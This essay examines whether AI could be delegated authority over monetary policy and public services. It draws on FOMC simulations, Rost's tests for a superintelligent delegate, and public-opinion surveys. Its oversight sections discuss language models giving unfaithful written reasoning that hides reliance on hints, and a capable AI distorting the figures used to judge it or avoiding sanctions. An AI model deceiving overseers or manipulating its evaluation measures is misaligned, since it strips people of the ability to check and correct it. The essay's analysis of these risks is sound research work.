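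*SimFOMC*, an article from the financial news site Blockworks, uses such predictions to argue for an all-AI committee. It reasons that a language model that can predict everything you would do could also do your job. But the models that imitate the committee rely on information that would no longer exist if the committee were replaced. FedSight used the members' own forecasts, and Kazinnik and Sinclair gave their agents the real interest rate and official statement from the previous meeting.

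Accurately imitating real decisions also has little to do with making good ones. If the Federal Reserve was too slow to raise rates in 2022, a perfect imitator would have been just as slow, and a program that acted sooner would have scored worse. Learning experiments such as Hinterlang and Tänzer's avoid this problem by judging rules by inflation and output, but they do so in simulated economies that may be unrealistic.

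None of these systems shows the limit of what AI can do. Hinterlang and Tänzer's neural networks had at most ten units in a layer, Dubey and colleagues chose a language model small enough to train on an old graphics card, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. A current model might forecast the economy much better, but it would be harder to test on past decisions because its training data includes more about how they turned out. Forecasts recorded in advance avoid that problem. Kazinnik and Sinclair planned to record one before every meeting from July 2026, but these forecasts will test only whether the system can predict the committee's decisions.

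### What central banks use AI for

Central banks already use AI to prepare decisions. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson report that the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, uses it to collect prices from websites. The Czech National Bank has tried language models for forecasting inflation. At the European Central Bank, staff who cannot program can type a question in ordinary language, and AI writes the code to find the data. At the Bank of England, *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to represent people who are not perfectly rational. The rate-setting experiments hold this side of the economy fixed.

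Kihara reported for Reuters in September 2025 that few central banks may be ready to let AI agents set monetary policy, though a growing number use AI to streamline their work. Kazinnik and Sinclair offer their simulated committee as a way for central banks to test reforms or political shocks, not to replace the real one.

Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson defend human judgement with the example of March 2020, when the Federal Reserve responded to the pandemic by cutting rates far below the level implied by Taylor's rule. This is a better argument against a fixed formula than against a modern AI. Given the data from that month, Kazinnik and Sinclair's AI agents also made a deep cut, to 0.78%, though the Federal Reserve cut further, to about 0.125%.

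Supporters of delegation could draw some support from another of Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson's examples. In a study of radiologists, an AI was more accurate than three-quarters of them, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses overall, apparently because they struggled to combine its advice with what they already knew. If officials have the same trouble, a legislature that keeps an AI only as an adviser could lose much of the benefit. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson conclude instead that organisations should redesign work so that people and AI complement each other.

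### An AI for chair of the Federal Reserve

In 2024 Vasant Dhar, who writes about AI, described a lunch where he had asked some central bankers whether AI could do their work. According to the economist Scott Sumner's account on Econlib, they came to think that AI might model the economy better than people can, but concluded that "we'd still need humans to blame". A better forecasting record would not answer this objection, because it concerns what happens after a mistake.

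Sumner himself would rather rely on markets, because investors would also use any AI that could forecast better than they do, and market prices would soon reflect its insights. He thought AI might be more useful for choosing the central bank's target, though he considered the AI of the time very far from being able to do this. Using AI to choose the target would give it influence over the goal as well as the means. Relying on markets is also less helpful for a wellbeing programme, because investors do not trade forecasts of a town's life satisfaction.

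The most complete design for an automated central bank is Charles Fitzgerald's Platformonomics satire. Every four years, Fitzgerald proposes software to replace the chair of the Federal Reserve. This time the candidate is Monet47, an AI agent that President Trump nominates in a mock press release. In the satire, its confirmation requires Senate approval and hyperinflation worse than Hungary's in 1946.

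Despite the jokes, Monet47 has a recognisable mandate. It must aim for 2% inflation and maximum sustainable employment, starting from a version of Taylor's rule and explaining every departure from it. It may not move interest rates by more than half a percentage point at a meeting, except in an emergency. Before each decision, it must ask the Federal Reserve's governors for written comments and summarise their disagreements. It must publish its data and assumptions in plain language, admit uncertainty and ignore political objectives. But the mandate, like the Federal Reserve's real one, does not rank its two goals.

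The FOMC keeps what Fitzgerald calls a "break-glass" override. To use it, the committee must send Congress a report, along with a short video "featuring music and dancing". The report must explain why the committee needs to intervene, what it will do differently, how this will affect the economy and when the AI will take over again.

Although the override in Fitzgerald's plan is a joke, it raises the question of who should have to explain themselves. A monetary policy committee now gives reasons for its own decisions. Under the plan, its members would also have to justify interfering with the AI's. Australia's override power similarly requires ministers to explain themselves to Parliament, but ministers are elected, unlike members of the FOMC. The requirement might be manageable for a few interest rate decisions a year. But if officials had to report to the legislature each time they reversed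 one of a wellbeing-optimizing AI's daily changes to local services, they would probably let most of its mistakes stand.

One reader turned the post into a working chatbot. Fitzgerald noticed that its information was out of date and its figure for the current interest rate was a percentage point too high. A log of its inputs would have contained the error, but someone would still have had to check the log to find it.

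## The case that the precedent fails when the delegate is an AI

Few legislators could set interest rates well, but they can all see whether inflation is near its target. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that delegation to experts has always depended on overseers being able to judge the results. He thinks such delegation would fail if the delegate were an AI far more capable than its overseers.

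Rost's argument concerns the capability gap, the difference between what a delegate can understand and what its overseers can check. Central bankers already know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators can consult their own economists, question the governor and compare inflation with the target. Rost calls central banks the most developed model of authority delegated to experts, and he thinks they are accountable because the gap is limited.

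### Six tests for an AI in government

Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any of them. He tries each test on an existing institution, then applies all six to a superintelligence, an AI far better than any person or institution at most of the work of governing. In his scenario, the constitution limits the AI to one defined area, and human institutions can suspend or abolish its role and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to follow the mandate, so the failures he finds do not depend on it rebelling.

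| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A secret formula used in criminal sentencing | Fails, and fixing it needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it disclose and justify its actions and face consequences? | Central banks | Badly weakened, but better technology might help |
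| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, whose terms lasted at most six months | Unsolved, but better technology might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails, and fixing it needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' right to object to draft European laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
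| Resilience | Can government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

An obvious objection is that an AI that people cannot understand was bound to fail tests based on democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on the tests, and that central banks largely satisfy them on accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish good human institutions from bad ones, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because three of the tests require overseers to understand a delegate that Rost has defined as far beyond them.

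### Why the checks on a central bank might fail together

Rost divides accountability into disclosure, justification and sanctions. A central bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify to legislators, and politicians can eventually replace those leaders. In his view, each check can make up for weaknesses in the others. A governor who discloses little still has to answer questions, and one who answers badly may not get another term.

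Suppose each of the three checks misses 30% of serious mistakes. If the checks fail independently, only 2.7% of serious mistakes get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if every check depends on the same overseers understanding the mistake, any mistake that gets past one check gets past them all, and 30% go unnoticed.

Rost expects something like this with a superintelligence. Overseers could not interpret what it disclosed or tell a good justification from a bad one, so they would not know when to punish it. It might also be able to avoid punishment. He classes accountability as a problem that better technology might solve, though he concedes that this may understate how long the joint failure would last.

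The checks on a central bank are less independent of one another than Rost suggests, because legislators rely heavily on the same inflation figures when they question a governor and when they consider a replacement. Legislators also oversee the bank without understanding everything it does. Tucker doubted that most of them could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, which is partly why he wanted an objective that outsiders could monitor. The precedent may therefore depend more on a measurable result than on a shared understanding of how to achieve it.

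This makes the precedent easier to extend to an AI, provided that the AI cannot distort the measure. Rost doubts that people could prevent a superintelligence from doing so. It could influence the figures they use to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those figures still reflected what people cared about.

### Useful authority and uncontrolled power

Rost thinks the most promising defence of AI authority comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following its instructions helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, ships' captains in fog have reason to avoid a collision. A harbour controller with radar has authority over them if they avoid collisions better by obeying than by trusting their own eyes, even if none of them knows how radar works. Similarly, a country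 that wants low inflation might achieve it better by leaving interest rates to a committee.

On Rost's reading of Raz, people must still be able to judge the authority's record by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the authority. Economists try to make this comparison for central banks, but it is difficult because the banks influence the economy that provides the evidence. Rost fears that a superintelligence would change so much that nobody could make the comparison.

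The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a good record would not satisfy him. In his sense, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life as they please, even if they never do. The classic example is a slave with a kind master, who is unfree because the kindness could end at any time. A government can avoid dominating its citizens if they share control over it equally. Rost argues that a superintelligence would dominate people however well it treated them, because they could not effectively contest what it did. The usual remedies, such as a narrower mandate or new officials, would not narrow the capability gap.

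But control doesn't always require equal ability. Someone who loses every game to a chess program can still switch it off. People can control an AI this way only if it cannot stop them and they can cope without it. Rost doubts that a superintelligence would meet the first condition, but a program that schedules clinics could meet both.

Citizens could also have formal powers over the AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) ranks arrangements by how much power they move from a single authority to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the authority decides alone. At the next three levels, citizens advise the authority, write decisions that it can veto, and make binding decisions, respectively. Above that, certain events automatically trigger a binding process, and at the highest level citizens also control when and how such processes happen. A law could, for example,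 require a randomly chosen panel of residents to review the wellbeing-optimizing AI whenever it cut a town's clinic hours by more than a tenth. If the panel's verdict were binding, residents would have real control without having to understand the AI's forecasts.

### Hidden reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning

Rost distinguishes reasoning people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. His example of hidden reasoning is COMPAS, a formula that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its developer kept the details as a trade secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use it in sentencing, but required a warning about its limitations. The formula was a fairly simple statistical model that people could have understood if the company had disclosed it.

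Rost considers only incomprehensible reasoning a lasting threat to legitimacy, because better tools or stricter disclosure laws can reveal hidden reasoning. A patient reader can follow even a difficult 200-page judicial opinion, because the judge and the reader think in much the same way. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since its advantage would come from kinds of thinking that people cannot do.

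This does not necessarily follow, because a good answer that is hard to find can still be easy to check. An AI that searched millions of clinic timetables might find one that no manager would have thought of. A manager could still confirm in a few minutes that the timetable kept every clinic open for enough hours and stayed within the budget. Rost accepts that if the reasoning is merely hidden, the legitimacy problem might have a technical solution.

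Philosophers disagree about how much explanations matter. Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, powerful people can rule legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those they act for. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that secrecy makes a human government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have duties in the same sense, so he thinks the usual standards apply to them less strongly and critics need new arguments. Rost cites Volkov to support Rost's own distinction, but Volkov's conclusion also casts doubt on judging an AI by standards written for people.

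### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An AI delegate could publish an explanation for every decision, but a false explanation would mislead its overseers. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) defines such reasoning as faithful if its steps are correct and changing them would change the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers ask it a question and then repeat the question with a misleading hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the model switches to the hinted answer while its written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently relied on hints without mentioning them. It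 also cites 2026 research showing that models often keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to perform well, so explanations of hard decisions may be more reliable than explanations of easy ones.

Suppose the wellbeing-optimizing AI says it closed a clinic early because few patients came in the evening. Engineers could rerun the decision with data showing many evening patients. If the AI still closed the clinic early, the number of patients probably did not determine its decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, suggests using such tests to train models to give more faithful explanations. Some other AI systems give no explanations to test, such as the programs that learned to set interest rates by trial and error, which produced only a number.

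Officials' published reasons can also be incomplete. *By Loyalty and Leverage* (Cain, 2026) finds that direct meetings with presidents have influenced the Federal Reserve. Minutes that discussed only inflation and jobs would not reveal this. An AI could be easier to check than a committee in this respect, because nobody can rerun a committee meeting without the president's influence to see whether the votes change.

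Members of a committee also hear one another's arguments, and those who disagree can publish their reasons. Several copies of the same AI model would offer less protection because they would be more likely to share blind spots. Legislators also have a lifetime's experience of human motives and know to look for ambition or loyalty to a president, but they have much less idea what to look for in an AI.

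Naked Capitalism's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker* (2023) argues that people can ask candidates for high office how they would act in hypothetical situations and make them justify their answers, but cannot do the same with an AI. However, an AI can respond to thousands of hypothetical cases, and engineers can compare its responses with what it later does. The article's point about punishment has held up better: people can try to hold an AI to account, "but it will not care".

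### What remains of the argument for a narrow system

The wellbeing-optimizing AI might be much less capable than Rost's superintelligence. It could be a specialised program that forecasts demand for clinics and jobseeker services and has no knowledge of politics. But a government might build it from a general-purpose model, as Kazinnik and Sinclair did with their simulated committee. Legal limits on what the AI could change would not then restrict what it could understand. Rost's argument applies more strongly to a general-purpose system, and would apply more strongly still to each more capable version.

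With a narrow program, the number of decisions is more of a worry than incomprehensible reasoning. Suppose the program changed three settings a day in each of 300 towns. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 900 changes would take 150 hours, a day's work for 20 people. A government could afford that, or could check a random sample. Reviewers would find it harder to notice the combined effect of hundreds of reasonable changes, such as a gradual shift of services away from people who rarely answer surveys.

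Legislators might even find it easier to judge this AI's results than a central bank's. A country has only one policy rate, so nobody can see what would have happened under another one. But a government could let the AI run services in half of its towns, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. This would provide the comparison that Raz's theory requires, but it would need large surveys. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a rise of 0.05 points in average life satisfaction four times out of five would take about 25,000 answers from each group. In practice it would take more, because people in the same town tend to give similar answers.

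Several of Rost's concerns apply even if the AI is not superintelligent. He writes that a delegate's role can grow because legislators may reward good results with more powers, a crisis may push the delegate beyond its mandate, or the boundaries of the mandate may be unclear. For example, changing bus timetables would soon help an AI that sets clinic hours do its job. Local government could slowly lose its role even if each extension was sensible and democratically approved.

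A government can also become unable to take its powers back. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that officials who rely on AI may lose the skills to manage without it. If the people who used to plan clinic hours have left, a minister who can legally switch off the AI may have nobody to do its work. Keeping some towns under human management would preserve those skills and provide the comparison group.

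The remaining concern is that an AI would not resist improper orders. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that disagreement among officials helps protect a liberal state, and that algorithms may remove it. A minister who wanted to punish towns that voted for the opposition would now need many managers to cooperate, and some might refuse or tell a journalist. With an AI, the minister might need cooperation only from the few people who control its instructions. This danger would exist even if the program were simple and everyone understood it.

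### AI tools for the overseers

Legislators already use economists to help them oversee central banks, and they could use AI tools in the same way. One AI could search another's decisions for patterns, test its explanations and translate its forecasts into plain language. Rost notes evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger AI models. He adds that current methods for examining a model's internal workings can identify individual features but do not explain whole decisions.

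Such tools would be most useful against hidden reasoning and large numbers of decisions. If legislators couldn't understand the delegate's reasoning at all, they would have to trust the AI that checked it, and someone would then have to check that AI. Two models from the same company might also make the same mistakes, so a second check could add much less protection than it seemed to. A legislature could reduce this risk by buying its tools from a different supplier and planting errors to see whether the tools found them. Legislators can understand the results of that test without understanding either AI.

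### What citizens accept

An AI that most people rejected would probably not keep its mandate for long, although public approval alone does not give an institution a right to rule. People generally prefer human decision-makers. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked people in six countries to choose between a person and an algorithm for ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. Strong majorities chose the person. Telling them about the person's expertise raised that majority by 3 percentage points, while telling them about the data behind the algorithm cut it by 11. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment in which people considered AI more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them.

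In an experiment reported in *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked roughly 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Donald Trump had appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. People were more willing to let AI set the rate when they learned that a president from the other party had appointed him. Coming to see the chair as an opponent raised support for AI by over 45%. Some of this support might therefore disappear once the respondents' own party chose the chair.

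People may like the results of using AI and still feel they have lost control. Wuttke and colleagues showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When a description said that AI handled routine work and brought benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the sense of having lost control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. It reached about 5.4 when the description also warned that the government might become dependent on the AI, that the AI's decisions were hard to challenge, or that its workings were hard to understand. With any of these warnings, about two-thirds or more of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

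The description of human officials included no equivalent warnings, so the experiment does not show whether criticism of the officials would have done similar damage. Comparing humans with AI can change how people judge each. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. People worried more about human recruiters if they had thought about AI first, and less about AI if they had thought about human recruiters first.

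People have more confidence in the usefulness of government AI than in its safeguards. In a 2025 survey for the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 43% of respondents were confident that it would improve services. Only 37% were confident that humans would keep control of critical decisions, 35% that it would treat people fairly, 34% that governments would be open about how they used it, and 32% that it would protect personal information.

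The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about how they wanted their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4% wanted another person to. Nearly half wanted to decide for themselves after AI had helped them understand the issues. 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people. The participants were mostly young and all had internet access, so they do not represent the world's population. Their answers suggest that many people who object to an AI delegate may dislike delegation itself, including to experts such as central bankers.

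## Whether speed is a reason for independence

A legislature with hundreds of members cannot debate every change to an interest rate or a clinic's opening hours, which is a good reason to delegate such decisions. It is a weaker reason to make the decision-maker independent of ministers, because ministers can act quickly too. On 16 September 1992, when Britain's Chancellor still controlled interest rates, the government raised them from 10% to 12% in the morning and announced a further rise to 15% in the afternoon, in a failed attempt to support the pound.

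Speed justifies independence only if political control would slow the delegate down. A minister who had to approve every decision in advance would do so, but one who could only reverse decisions afterwards would not.

### When events outrun parliaments

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has developed the best-known theory of why legislatures fall behind. In Zantvoort's summary, Rosa claims that technology, the economy and society now change too fast for democracies to manage them through slow deliberation. He thinks modern capitalist societies need acceleration to keep their institutions going, even if many of their members dream of a slower life, but he stressed in an interview that he was not recommending it (Torres and Rosa 2021).

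The political scientist William Scheuerman, in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), borrows Rosa's division of acceleration into three kinds. Technology speeds up travel, communication and production. Social change speeds up, so people may switch occupations several times in a life instead of doing their parents' work. Daily life speeds up as people fit more into each day and sleep less. All this makes laws go out of date sooner, and the problem is worst for constitutions, which are meant to set rules for an indefinite future.

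Scheuerman's book *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* applies the idea to the separation of powers. The executive was meant to act quickly, while legislatures and courts were meant to deliberate, so power shifts towards the executive as the world speeds up. Scheuerman considers this a danger and looks for ways to counteract it. His theory offers little support for independent central banks, because legislatures lose power to presidents and ministers, the people central banks need protection from.

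The evidence for the theory is thin. In the research plan *SLOMODEMO proposal*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen writes that the theory "lacks causal and empirical precision". Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and ‘Slow Democracy’*, points out that governments can often regulate fast-moving things, such as private investment within their borders, but often fail to deal with slow ones, such as an ageing population or global warming. He also distinguishes how fast politicians act from how fast they appear to act. For example, a mayor may promise an immediate response and then spend weeks consulting people in private.

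Others defend slowness itself. *In praise of sluggish politics* (Eagleton, 2024) reviews the work of the political theorist Jonathan White, who regards long deliberation and the chance to change course as strengths of democracy. This defence is more convincing when a country is deciding whether to put low inflation ahead of employment than when its parliament is debating whether the policy rate should be 3.75% or 4%.

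### Delegation as a way round deadlock

Legislatures can also be slow because their members disagree. In the US Senate, a minority can block most laws, so a law may stay the same while its effects change. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) uses a simple model to explain how legislators who cannot agree on a new policy might still agree to let an agency choose one.

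In one of their examples, two legislators must both consent to any change. On a scale of possible outcomes, the first wants 0 and the second wants 2. The existing law produces 1.5. Next year, conditions will shift the outcome by half a point up or down, so the same law will produce either 1 or 2. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what he or she wants, so both dislike uncertainty.

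If the law stays as it is, the first legislator expects a total loss of 4.75 over the two years, and the second expects 0.75. If an agency keeps the outcome at 1.5 in both years, the losses fall to 4.5 and 0.5. The outcome is no closer on average to either legislator's ideal, but both gain because it varies less. They would accept any agency whose preferred outcome was between 1.39 and 1.54.

Lawmakers could not get the same benefit by promising to adjust the law themselves, because once conditions had shifted, one of them would like the new outcome and refuse to cooperate. For the same reason, they could not agree to overrule the agency later. Callander and Krehbiel say that this deadlock shelters the agency in a "supermajority bunker".

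In this model, the agency must be insulated from legislators, because it couldn't keep outcomes steady if they could easily overrule it. The legislature's own voting rules provide that insulation, so the agency needs no fixed terms or limits on dismissal. The agency also knows no more than the legislators and works no faster. A British government with a secure majority can pass a law in days, so it has less need of an agency to escape deadlock, and an agency there would have no protection from being overruled.

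### An agency that cannot make a deal

Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024) conclude in *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* that legislatures are more flexible than agencies, contrary to what defenders of agencies usually assume. In their model, two parties disagree about policy, and either may be in power when a shock changes what everyone wants. Policymakers may also be biased, meaning that they want something different from what society wants, perhaps because lobbyists have influenced them.

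Before anyone knows what the shock will be, society decides which policies the party in power may choose on its own. If society delegates to an agency, the party in power appoints a head who shares its views, and the head must choose a permitted policy. If society leaves the matter to the legislature, the party in power can also choose a policy outside the permitted set if the other party agrees. This freedom to renegotiate is the only difference between the two institutions.

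Suppose two parties in a legislature must agree on how much to spend on relief in a downturn, and spending is now £10 billion. In a mild downturn, the cautious party wants £9.5 billion and the generous party wants £11.5 billion. In a severe downturn, they want £11 billion and £13 billion. The legislature does nothing in a mild downturn, because any change would displease one of the parties. In a severe downturn, both want to spend more than £10 billion, so spending rises. If the cautious party is in power, it gets the £11 billion it wants. If the generous party is in power, it can get £12 billion, because the cautious party finds that no worse than staying at £10 billion.

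If voters want the midpoint between the parties, which is £10.5 billion in a mild downturn and £12 billion in a severe one, these results are fairly good. An agency free to choose would do worse, since its spending would differ by £2 billion depending on which party had appointed its head. But suppose that contractors have lobbied both parties, so that the midpoint is £3 billion more than voters want. Voters would then like to spend £7.5 billion in a mild downturn and £9 billion in a severe one, and every deal between the parties costs too much. The table shows the average gap between spending and what voters want, if both kinds of downturn are equally likely and each party is equally likely to be in power.

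| Who decides | Parties share voters' aims on average | Both parties want £3 billion too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agency with a free choice | £1 billion | £3 billion |
| Agency that must spend one fixed sum | £0.75 billion | £0.75 billion |
| Legislature that can renegotiate | £0.5 billion | £2.5 billion |

The fixed sum is £11.25 billion in the first case and £8.25 billion in the second. Starting from a figure lower than £10 billion would not solve the legislature's problem in the second case, because the parties would still agree to spend at least what the cautious party wants, which is £2 billion too much.

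Dovis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the bias is small compared with the disagreement between the parties, society does better with the legislature, which ignores small shocks and responds to large ones. When the bias is large, society does better with an agency, because it can give the agency a narrow mandate that the parties cannot bargain their way out of. On this account, an agency's advantage is that the law can restrain it, not that it can respond quickly.

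Dovis and colleagues argue that a central bank can change interest rates often and still have a narrow mandate, as long as it has only instrument independence. They warn against giving central banks goals such as slowing climate change or reducing inequality just because Congress has failed to act. Policy could then change with each new appointment, as it has in US environmental enforcement, where regulators sent polluters far fewer fines and violation notices under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton.

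### What the result depends on

The model assumes that bargaining takes no time, so it cannot measure the harm a slow legislature does. It shows that one can argue for agencies without appealing to speed, but not that speed has no value. If the parties in the example needed six months to agree on relief, the legislature's advantage in the first column could easily disappear.

It also assumes that unbiased judges enforce the mandate and that the head of the agency always shares the views of the party in power. The second assumption explains much of the contrast with Callander and Krehbiel, whose agency wants the same thing whoever wins the election. Their agency therefore makes policy steadier, while the agency in the later model can make it more erratic. A real central bank whose members have long terms that end in different years falls somewhere between the two. Long terms keep a delegate's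 aims steady, which is a better argument for insulation than speed is. An AI would keep the same aims until somebody rewrote its instructions, so a legislature that wanted steadiness would have to make it hard for a new government to rewrite those instructions on its own.

A narrow mandate is also useful only if it lasts. Dovis and colleagues find that politicians would usually abandon a mandate that protected voters from an ordinary bias. In the relief example, both parties would vote to loosen the agency's limit. A mandate that solves time inconsistency is more likely to last, because politicians benefit if people believe they will keep inflation low. This is true only if they set the mandate before firms and workers agree on wages.

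By these criteria, a wellbeing-optimizing AI has a weak claim to independence. Parties mostly disagree about which towns and people should get more help, and under the model, the legislature settles such disagreements. The claim would be stronger if both parties had been neglecting the same people for years, but then they would probably also agree to rewrite the AI's mandate.

### How quickly institutions moved in 2020

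The pandemic allows a direct comparison of how quickly the Federal Reserve and Congress acted. The Federal Reserve cut its policy rate by half a percentage point on 3 March 2020 and by another full point on Sunday 15 March, without waiting for the meeting it had scheduled for that week. Congress passed an $8 billion health package that became law on 6 March. Its main relief bill, worth about $2.2 trillion, was introduced in the Senate on 19 March and passed there on the 25th. The House passed it and the president signed it on the 27th, 12 days after the Federal Reserve's final cut.

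Congress was slower to decide, but its decision reached households sooner. The first payments from the relief law arrived in mid-April, while rate cuts take much longer to have their full effect. This delay makes a fast decision less valuable.

Congress is rarely that quick. In the previous US recession, which began in December 2007, Congress passed tax rebates within about two months but didn't pass its main stimulus law until February 2009. The Federal Reserve had begun cutting rates in September 2007. This fits the prediction that legislators agree to respond once a shock is large enough.

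Agencies can be slow as well. The Regulatory Review describes a study of nearly 350 laws that gave the US Interior Department power to make rules. The median time from the law to a draft rule was just over a year when Congress gave narrow instructions and many years when it gave broad ones. Deadlines also made a prompt response more likely, as did hearings before the law passed. The Federal Reserve was fast in 2020 because a small group already had legal authority over a single instrument, and a finance minister with the same authority could have been just as fast.

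### Fewer votes at the Federal Reserve

Speed does not seem to be the main reason for delegating interest rates. If it were, central banks would want to set them as often as possible, but the Federal Reserve is about to set them less often. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, announced on 28 October 2026 that its committee would still meet eight times a year but would not vote on rates every time (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). It will hold seven rate votes in 2027, and Warsh expects six in 2028.

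Warsh's reason was that good policy also requires time "for thinking anew about big questions", which regular meetings about the latest data do not provide. He called the schedule an institutional choice that affects the quality of the committee's decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026), the committee will discuss strategy on 26 and 27 October 2027 and hold its last vote of the year on 16 and 17 November. It will then take December off, according to Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first ‘strategy-only’ meeting* (2026).

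In *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, the economist Stefan Gerlach (2026) considers holding fewer meetings a minor change but describes a possible drawback. The longer the committee goes between votes, the further the actual interest rate drifts from the one it would choose if it could adjust continuously. Each vote is therefore more likely to change the rate, and by a large amount.

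For example, suppose the ideal rate rises by two percentage points in a year. With eight votes, the committee can keep up by raising its rate a quarter of a point each time. With six, at least two of the rises have to be half a point.

Gerlach expects markets to become more volatile around each vote and speeches between meetings to matter more, although Warsh wants the Federal Reserve to influence markets less and give fewer signals. The committee would also have to look further ahead and might need more emergency rate changes. It could limit these problems by changing rates at a strategy meeting if necessary.

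Other central banks follow very different schedules. Gerlach notes that Indonesia's sets policy every month, while Switzerland's and Singapore's do so every quarter. US law requires only four meetings a year. The Bank of England's committee had to meet every month until Parliament relaxed the rule in 2016, and it has since gone from twelve regular meetings a year to eight.

These differences suggest that a central bank must act fast enough for its task but gains little from acting faster. A wellbeing programme could gain more from frequent changes, since a clinic that is overcrowded this evening could stay open longer tomorrow. But a local manager could make that change just as quickly and would still answer to a minister.

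### How many decisions each hearing has to cover

Frequent decisions are also harder to oversee. US law requires the chair of the Federal Reserve to testify twice a year before a committee of each house of Congress. With six rate votes a year instead of eight, each round of hearings has to cover three decisions rather than four. Legislators can read the minutes of all three and ask about each one. In this respect Warsh's reform makes scrutiny easier, though he has also shortened the Fed's policy statements and his own press conferences.

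An AI that adjusted policy every day would make about 180 rounds of changes between hearings. If each round contained 900 changes, as in the earlier example, legislators would face about 164,000 changes at each hearing. To keep to three rounds per hearing, they would have to hold about 120 hearings a year.

The comparison exaggerates the problem if most of the changes follow from one policy. Legislators could ask why the AI favours evening opening in poorer towns, just as they ask a central bank governor about the general approach to inflation, and leave auditors to check samples of the changes. This would work well if the AI applied the same policy for six months. It would work less well if the AI kept revising its policy as it learned, because a policy that legislators questioned in June might be replaced by July.

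A legislature could reduce the load by letting the AI experiment at any time but making it wait for a quarterly review before it extends a change to the whole country. The AI could still respond daily to local problems. The delay would do little harm for slow-acting changes such as new job-search support.

### Formulas that act without a delegate

A legislature can also get a fast response by writing a formula into law. Social Security pensions in the US have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Before that, Congress had to vote for each increase. The 1972 law that introduced the automatic increases also raised pensions by 20%, and the raise reached pensioners a month before the election. Another federal formula, dating from 1970, extends unemployment benefits, usually by 13 weeks, in states where unemployment is high and rising.

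Such formulas leave no discretion, so there is nobody to insulate. They could also help Callander and Krehbiel's deadlocked legislators. A law in their model can prescribe one policy or a range, but it cannot include a rule such as "move policy up by half a point if conditions push the outcome down by half a point". If it could, the legislators could agree on the adjustment before they knew which of them it would favour, and they would not need an agency. In practice, such a rule requires a reliable statistic that tracks the change in conditions.

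Formulas can respond late. Social Security benefits rose by 5.9% in January 2022, based on price rises up to the previous autumn, but by June prices were rising by about 9% a year. Pensioners waited until the following January for an increase of 8.7%. Formulas can also contain mistakes. The 1972 law accidentally compensated future pensioners twice for inflation, and Congress took five years to correct the error.

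In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically at the start of a recession. Payments would begin when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. In 2020 this formula would have acted six weeks later than Congress, which passed its relief law in March. The March unemployment figure barely reflected the pandemic, so the payments would have had to wait for the April figure, which came out on 8 May. A formula that used weekly benefit claims could have reacted in March. In the summer of 2024 unemployment passed Sahm's threshold but no recession followed, so the government would have sent out payments that the economy did not need.

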